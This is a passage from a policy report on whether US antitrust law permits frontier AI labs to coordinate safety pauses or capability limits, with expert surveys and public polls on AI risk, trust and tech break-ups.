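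The accord raises little antitrust risk because it does not limit what the companies make or when they make it. For the same reason, it does not slow the race in Gan's model. The president's approval would not have protected a stronger agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the companies immune, because Congress had not granted them immunity.

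### How a court would judge a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids separate companies to make agreements that restrain trade. A court would judge a joint pause in three steps:

1. It would decide whether the companies had agreed. A company that slows down for its own reasons is safe, even if its rivals notice and do the same.
2. It would choose a test. Under the per se rule, an agreement is illegal whatever the reasons for it. Under the rule of reason, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.
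3. If the rule of reason applied, the court would carry out that weighing.

Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements that fix prices, divide markets or limit output. A pause is, in form, a limit on output, because the companies promise not to develop or sell certain products for a time. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that limits on output are so likely to harm competition that judges ordinarily need not examine them one by one.

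Courts do not always apply the per se rule. In the NCAA case, which concerned college football, the court used the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience of a type of agreement. That would be the labs' better argument, since no court has ruled on a safety pause. The comparison with football is weaker because labs can build models without agreeing on anything.

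Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have trouble using safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to careless work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition is good for the public, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that it is an exception.

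The engineers' argument is very close to the argument for an AI pause. A safety argument can help a defendant when an agreement gives customers a better product, for example through a common technical standard. The labs would instead be arguing that competition makes them careless, which is the result in most of the race models. A judge could accept that result and still rule against the labs, because the court's task is to protect competition.

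Felstead sees a possible way round this ruling. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the labs, so a court might be more lenient towards a pause that begins after a failed test and has outside monitors. The risk to bystanders is a strong reason to allow a pause, but it fits poorly in an antitrust case because harm to bystanders is not harm to competition. Legislatures usually deal with such harm through separate laws, as they do with pollution.

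The labs might regret agreeing to pause even if they won an antitrust lawsuit over it. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and private customers who win collect three times their losses. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by $2 a month for 10 million people over a year. Their losses would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars could afford that, but their lawyers would have good reason to advise against the risk.

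This caution seems to have prevented some cooperation already. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Those members would benefit from an exemption, so he is not a neutral source. Antitrust concerns did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models in 2025, though they tested only models that were already public.

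### Why a pause that works is easier to prosecute

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under this plan, outsiders or the labs would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop work on similar models and publish no related research. Other developers would receive a warning and do the same. Researchers would then study the danger and develop safeguards, and work would resume once the models met safety thresholds.

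Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What commits the labs | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Any lab can carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, with some case for the rule of reason | Labs can refuse to sign |
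| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | High, with a serious danger of the per se rule | Labs can refuse to sign |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it | A government has to adopt it |

The version with an auditor is meant to avoid a direct agreement between competitors. Suppose a Claude model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons. The auditor tells Anthropic to stop work on it and tells OpenAI to stop work on similar models, although OpenAI's models have not failed any tests. The companies don't have to speak to each other, but OpenAI still produces less because of a result at Anthropic, and each company signed knowing that the other would have the same duty.

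US courts have dealt with similar arrangements. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one at a time to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each agreed only if its competitors did the same. An appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. An independent auditor with objective tests would have a much better purpose than a retailer trying to weaken its rivals, and Felstead thinks this could help the labs argue for the rule of reason. The better purpose would not settle whether the labs had agreed with one another.

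Anthropic wants any pause to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Such details would make the pause more likely to last, but each would also help someone who sued:

- A written commitment lets each lab rely on the others, and shows a court exactly what they agreed.
- Warnings about failed tests reach the other labs in time to act. They also leave a dated record of competitors discussing unreleased products.
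- Inspections catch cheating. The need for them suggests that each lab's restraint depended on the restraint of the rest.
- Penalties keep a lab in the pause when leaving would pay. They are good evidence that the lab was no longer free to decide for itself.

A pause without these features would be lawful, but the labs would have little reason to trust it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, two firms can hold back without a contract if each quickly sees when the other speeds up. Courts generally do not treat firms watching and responding to each other in this way as an agreement, and Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for this point. Public reports from evaluators such as METR could therefore support a slowdown that is both lawful and fairly stable, at least among two or three labs.

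OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but could hardly assist a competitor without the competitor's consent, and the result might be an illegal agreement. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that OpenAI may never have to test it.

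Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate companies, so breaking up an AI lab could make a pause legally harder. OpenAI's board can halt all of the company's research without raising a Section 1 issue. If a court split OpenAI in two, the same halt would require an agreement between competitors. A government that broke up a frontier lab and wanted the option of a pause would have to create a legal way for the new companies to agree to one at the same time as the break-up.

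### Cartel or safety measure

The cartel argument starts from the companies' finances. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies cannot recover the cost of their models because customers switch so easily. When he asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, all said they could switch with a click. Each lab must therefore keep paying for better models to retain its customers. The labs could stop this spending only by agreeing not to compete, which is illegal and would leave the market to cheap Chinese models. In Doctorow's view, fear of superintelligence gives them a story to tell when they ask the government for help with both problems.

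The incentive he describes is real. Training new models is one of a lab's largest costs, and a joint pause would reduce it for every lab while subscribers kept paying the same for products that improved more slowly. Competitors have also been accused before of using a public benefit as cover. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

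In Gan's model, a common limit makes AI safer because the labs stop competing to be first, and Doctorow expects them to profit for the same reason. The same agreement could therefore prevent a catastrophe and make its members richer, so Doctorow's argument doesn't show that the danger is invented. The labs' insistence on including other countries could also reflect concern for either safety or profit. A worldwide pause would be safer than an American one, and it would also remove the Chinese competition that limits what American labs can charge.

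Felstead takes the suspicion of cartels seriously. He does not want to give AI labs a general exemption, and he expects the industry to remain a priority for antitrust enforcement. He argues for a narrow protection with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he suggests that a law could permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

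The July bill meets only part of that standard. A court could review a joint delay, but the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The bill also withholds from the public the notices that companies would send to the Justice Department. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a notice might describe an unfixed weakness. But customers could then pay for a slower product without learning that the companies had agreed to make it slower. Congress could improve the bill by having each delay expire after, say, 90 days unless the companies show that the danger remains, and by requiring publication of the companies' names and the length of the delay.

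Just Security describes cases in which a narrow exemption could help the public even if one distrusts the labs. Suppose three labs would each let the government test a new model for 90 days instead of 30, but none wants to lose 60 days of sales to the others. If they could agree to wait together, the government would get more time and no lab would fall behind the others. A joint delay could also make it harder to copy dangerous abilities. If Anthropic limits a new model to trusted partners while OpenAI sells one that is just as capable, a Chinese lab can distil OpenAI's model by training its own on the outputs.

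The Just Security article comes from people whose institute advised the bill's sponsors on it, so they have an interest in the bill. Their example about distillation also overlaps with Doctorow's complaint. They and Doctorow both think Chinese open models are only a few months behind, but he values those models as an alternative that keeps American companies from charging too much, while they fear them because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. A delay to prevent distillation would do more for the companies' profits than a delay to fix a dangerous model, so regulators would have more reason to question it.

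### Four ways to remove the legal risk

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Federal lawsuits, while the policy lasts | States and customers can still sue |
| Business review letter | A Justice Department lawsuit over one proposed plan | Takes months |
| Safe harbour | Antitrust lawsuits, if the companies meet its conditions | No lab has to join, and labs may abuse it |
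| Law that orders a slowdown | Antitrust lawsuits over obeying it | Congress has to set the limits, and foreign labs may ignore them |

Agency guidance is the easiest to provide. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines, and several think tanks urged them to cover AI safety. Guidance could encourage labs to share test results or report incidents to each other, which courts might well allow already. It would help less with a pause, because it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

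A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This suits a long-term project with a written contract, but it is of little use to researchers who discover a weakness and need to call a competitor the next day. The department may also decline to write a favourable letter if it thinks the labs are trying to protect themselves from competition.

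A safe harbour is a law that protects certain conduct in advance, and Congress has two models for one. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow safety pauses. The July bill follows the other model, a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The agencies told companies in April 2014 that such sharing was generally legal, but many stayed cautious until Congress acted 20 months later, a delay longer than the whole takeoff in Gan's main scenario.

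A safe harbour would also leave the companies to decide when to pause, for how long and with whom. A lab that stayed out would gain on the more cautious labs that paused. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, opposed government reviews in May, so he might well refuse to join.

A law requiring labs to stop at a certain level of danger would avoid this problem, because it would also bind reluctant labs. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, but he thinks it is the least likely in the near term. Such a law would also answer much of the cartel argument, because public officials would decide when a pause began and ended, although the companies would certainly lobby over where Congress set the limits.

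The four remedies require different amounts of trust in the companies. A safe harbour is close to stewardship, with a court as a backstop, while a legal duty to slow down is cooperation under binding oversight. Congress could combine these approaches by passing an exemption now and having it expire when a binding law takes effect. This would let the labs respond to an emergency in the meantime, but it could also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass the permanent law.

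### Limits on capability instead of a pause

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a new proposal. The labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

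Unlike a pause, a capability limit stops only the leading lab, so the others can keep working and catch up. That makes a head start less valuable, which reduces the danger in Gan's model. But it could also leave several labs level at the limit, all waiting to pass it. A close race is the most dangerous kind in the version of Armstrong's model where teams know each other's strength, so safety would depend heavily on how strictly someone checked the safeguards.

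The labs would also need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so a lower number means a better model. Perplexity takes little computation and gives one number for every model.

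Anthropic answered on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Labs at the limit would have a strong reason to do more of it, and their models could become more dangerous while the official measure stayed the same.

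A better measure would not solve the legal problem. Felstead's 2025 paper lists joint limits on capabilities, pauses and delayed releases among the agreements that a court might treat as restrictions on output. Altman and Brockman can propose such limits in public, and Kaplan can publish figures, because neither act is an agreement. The legal risk would begin if the labs promised one another to stay below a certain number.

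## What experts and the public think

The views of experts and voters will partly determine whether Congress exempts AI labs from antitrust law or breaks them up. Surveys can show what experts consider likely and what the public considers legitimate, but not whether a policy would make AI safer. A majority could be wrong about a break-up, either by favouring one that would worsen the AI race or by opposing one that would prevent a disaster.

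### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers share the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused only by misreading them.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. Each expert had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had produced at least three substantial pieces of research. At least 102 worked at universities, but only 12 worked in government and nine at frontier AI companies, so the results mostly reflect the views of people outside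 both.

Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The panel also overlaps with the researchers behind the race models. The Anh Han co-wrote both *To regulate or not* and the study, and many of the study's authors also served as panellists. The panel's concern about racing is therefore not entirely independent of the evidence from those models.

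The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only those they knew well. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risk, and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts.

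| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The study calls race dynamics "competitive dynamics". The experts gave them almost the same average severity as the concentration of power, about 3.5 out of 5, and the margins of error for the two probabilities overlap. The study therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether to pursue a horizontal break-up, which would probably reduce one of these dangers and increase the other.

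The experts expected mitigations to reduce the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about 40%. One explained that such measures "target safety, not competition" and that antitrust moves slowly. Another thought racing would be fairly easy to reduce, for example by having developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their descriptions of the mitigations brief, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and the expected improvement can't be attributed to any one policy.

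### What a 14 to 17% risk means

Under business as usual, the experts on average estimated a 17% chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics and a 14% chance from governance failure, which means rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI. These estimates were personal judgments, and they differed widely. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%.

The two figures can't be added, because the same disaster could count under both. The expert who said 40% saw weak governance as a direct cause of racing.

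A "catastrophe" in this study can also be smaller than the word suggests. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a tenth of OpenAI's reported valuation. One expert calculated that losses would reach that level if a million programmers each lost a year's pay of $100,000. Another, rating the concentration of power, considered what investors would lose in start-ups that dominant firms might ruin, and counted this as severe harm, one level below catastrophe. The ratings therefore combine the dangers that AI safety researchers fear with the economic harms that concern critics of corporate power.

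Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. Experts in a field also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

### Two protections that could fail together

The experts also rated how responsible seven groups were for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and so did the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Members of the public mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Companies that provide computing power or data scored comparatively low, but some companies, such as Google, are both providers and developers.

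Supporters of stewardship can't take the developers' high scores as a sign of trust, because "responsible" combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a role in causing the harm. An expert could give developers a 5 whether they thought OpenAI was the main source of a danger or the company best able to prevent it.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the protections provided by the two groups with the most responsibility, AI developers and governments, may weaken together. Competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage, which tempts it to ask the government for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. The same pressure can undermine both the company's precautions and the government's. Suppose each protection fails 10% of the time. Both would fail together 1% of the time if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always had the same cause.

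This warning is an interpretation, since the experts did not rate the connection. Some events of 2026 fit it, such as Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and Musk and Zuckerberg's calls to Trump opposing government reviews. But OpenAI had reportedly supported the reviews, so competition does not always make companies ask for weaker rules.

If the warning is right, a partnership between companies and government is less safe than it looks, because neither can be relied on to make up for the other's failures. A horizontal break-up could put more pressure on both. But Saeri and colleagues also see the concentration of power as a matter for competition policy, because it comes from market structure, which a company's safety team can't change.

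### Antitrust experts on an exemption

The Delphi study ended months before the labs asked for an antitrust exemption. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". It offered two answers:

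- No exemption is needed, because existing law can distinguish genuine, narrow cooperation on safety from plain restraints on competition.
- "An exemption or guidance is needed", because such agreements carry an obvious antitrust risk whatever their motive.

Most of the experts rejected an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. That view fits neither option well, because the second option combines guidance with the exemption that most of them opposed. A count of votes would not have shown this, but the experts explained their reasons in writing.

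Two of them expected Congress to write a poor exemption, with rules that short-term politics might shape or new technology might make obsolete. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, and asked for "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, which the Supreme Court had arguably ruled out in the engineers' case. One opponent of an exemption favoured regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe.

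The Chamber chose the panel, which it describes as politically diverse, and published the answers anonymously. It quotes seven answers but does not say how many people replied, so it is unclear how many people "most" refers to. The panel's expertise makes the answers useful evidence on whether a joint pause needs a new law, but not on how much a pause would reduce the danger from AI.

### Trust in companies and in government

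Most Americans have little confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly, and most have little confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 59% answered "not too much" or "none". Asked the same about the government's ability "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", 67% gave one of those answers.

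In August 2024 these figures were 59% and 62%, so only distrust of the government had grown. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests this is partly because many people judge regulation by who is in the White House.

Other polls used broader or narrower terms. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted "businesses" a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, but "businesses" includes companies of every kind and size. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) separates AI companies from large technology companies and gives net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who don't. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, and the federal government lower still. The public seems to see only a small difference between the two kinds of company, though some people may have had Google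 in mind for both.

The government does better than the companies on a different question. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in June 2026, 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% thought the opposite. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. The polls needn't conflict, since a person can consider the government incompetent and the companies dangerous.

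### Breaking up technology companies

The groups that pay for polls on break-ups often have a stake in the answer. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, commissioned the *April 2026 Antitrust Survey* (2026) of 2,880 likely voters, conducted from 3 to 9 April. Respondents were told that "America is currently in a race with China" to develop the best AI, then asked whether "breaking up America's leading tech companies would help or hurt" the country in this race. In response, 38% said it would hurt, 21% said it would help, 16% expected no impact and 25% were unsure.

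NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) took this result to mean that break-ups were "a self-own", although 62% of the voters did not say that break-ups would hurt. The question also didn't measure support for a break-up. Someone could support one despite expecting it to help China, or oppose one despite expecting it to have no effect on China.

The rest of the survey shows how much an introduction can matter.

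| What NetChoice told voters first | What it asked | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court had ruled for Meta, and the FTC appealed "despite this loss" | Is the appeal a good use of public money? | 24% | 56% |
| The FTC said a merger of two glue brands would raise prices | Is the lawsuit a good use of public money? | 40% | 38% |
| Critics say Europe's Digital Markets Act stifles innovation and punishes American companies | Should Congress pass similar laws? | 27% | 45% |
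| European rules made companies remove features | Should the US adopt them if you might lose features you use? | 25% | 56% |

Voters heard the FTC's reasons for the glue case but not for the Meta case. The cases differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap in support. The introduction to the Meta question also overstated Judge Boasberg's ruling by stating that the court had found Meta's purchases legal.

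Voters could each choose two top national priorities, and only 2% chose breaking up large technology companies. The same share chose winning the AI race against China, so the result does little to help opponents of break-ups.

An earlier poll by the same firm produced a much higher figure. TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025) questioned 2,020 registered voters on 4–7 April 2025 for TechNet, a network of technology executives. *Americans See Tech as Key to U.S. Global Competitiveness* (2025), also from TechNet, reports that 62% thought break-ups would put the country at a disadvantage against adversaries like China. The gap between 62% and 38% is too large to be sampling error. Opinion may have changed in the year between the polls, but it is also easier to agree that break-ups would put the country at a general "disadvantage" than that they would make it lose a race.

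A poll commissioned by small technology companies found the opposite. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults from 6 to 13 July 2026 for the Little Tech Association, whose founders include Yelp and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71% thought technology companies had too much power, and that 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against them, while 3% were opposed. But enforcing those laws can mean blocking a merger or banning a contract, so this result doesn't show that 68% want a break-up.

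A politician's name on a proposal can also affect how people respond to it. Sharyl Attkisson's *Most voters say they back Trump’s antitrust push* (2025) describes a poll of 1,124 likely voters on 7–9 November 2025 about a package of proposals from Trump, including one to break up companies that compete with the sellers on their own platforms. Among Republicans, 76% supported the package, compared with 36% of Democrats. In the Little Tech poll, which was about the companies' power in general, opinions cut across party lines.

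### Support for rules

Support for safety rules is higher and depends less on the wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between several pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 14%. National-security testing of the most capable models had the lowest support of any form of oversight, at 59%. Wording therefore changed support by 19 points, but a majority still favoured oversight. The institute favours regulation, and "no regulation" is a weak alternative, but pollsters without that interest find similar support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

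Public support for AI rules doesn't seem to weaken much when pollsters mention China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that registered voters consistently chose rules when asked to weigh them against the American lead. The survey covered 1,741 voters from 5 to 18 February 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 80% of adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said this about competing with China.

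The same poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, 63% had told Pew "too quickly", even with "not sure" as an option, which 16% chose. The two pollsters worded the question differently and got similar results, which makes this one of the more reliable findings. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

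People agree less about who should make the rules. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,800 voters on 17–19 December 2025 (*Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech*, 2026). In it, 57% wanted states to be able to regulate AI to meet local needs, and 24% wanted to stop states from doing so, so that companies would not face a patchwork of rules (Axios, *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, 2026). The second option might have drawn more support if it had mentioned the public's interest in a single national standard as well as the companies' interest.

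Voters can want a regulator while doubting that the present government could run one. About two-thirds of Americans had that doubt in June 2026, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In the Little Tech poll, fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI, and nearly half trusted none of the listed institutions, which included Congress, the Trump administration and small businesses. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it.
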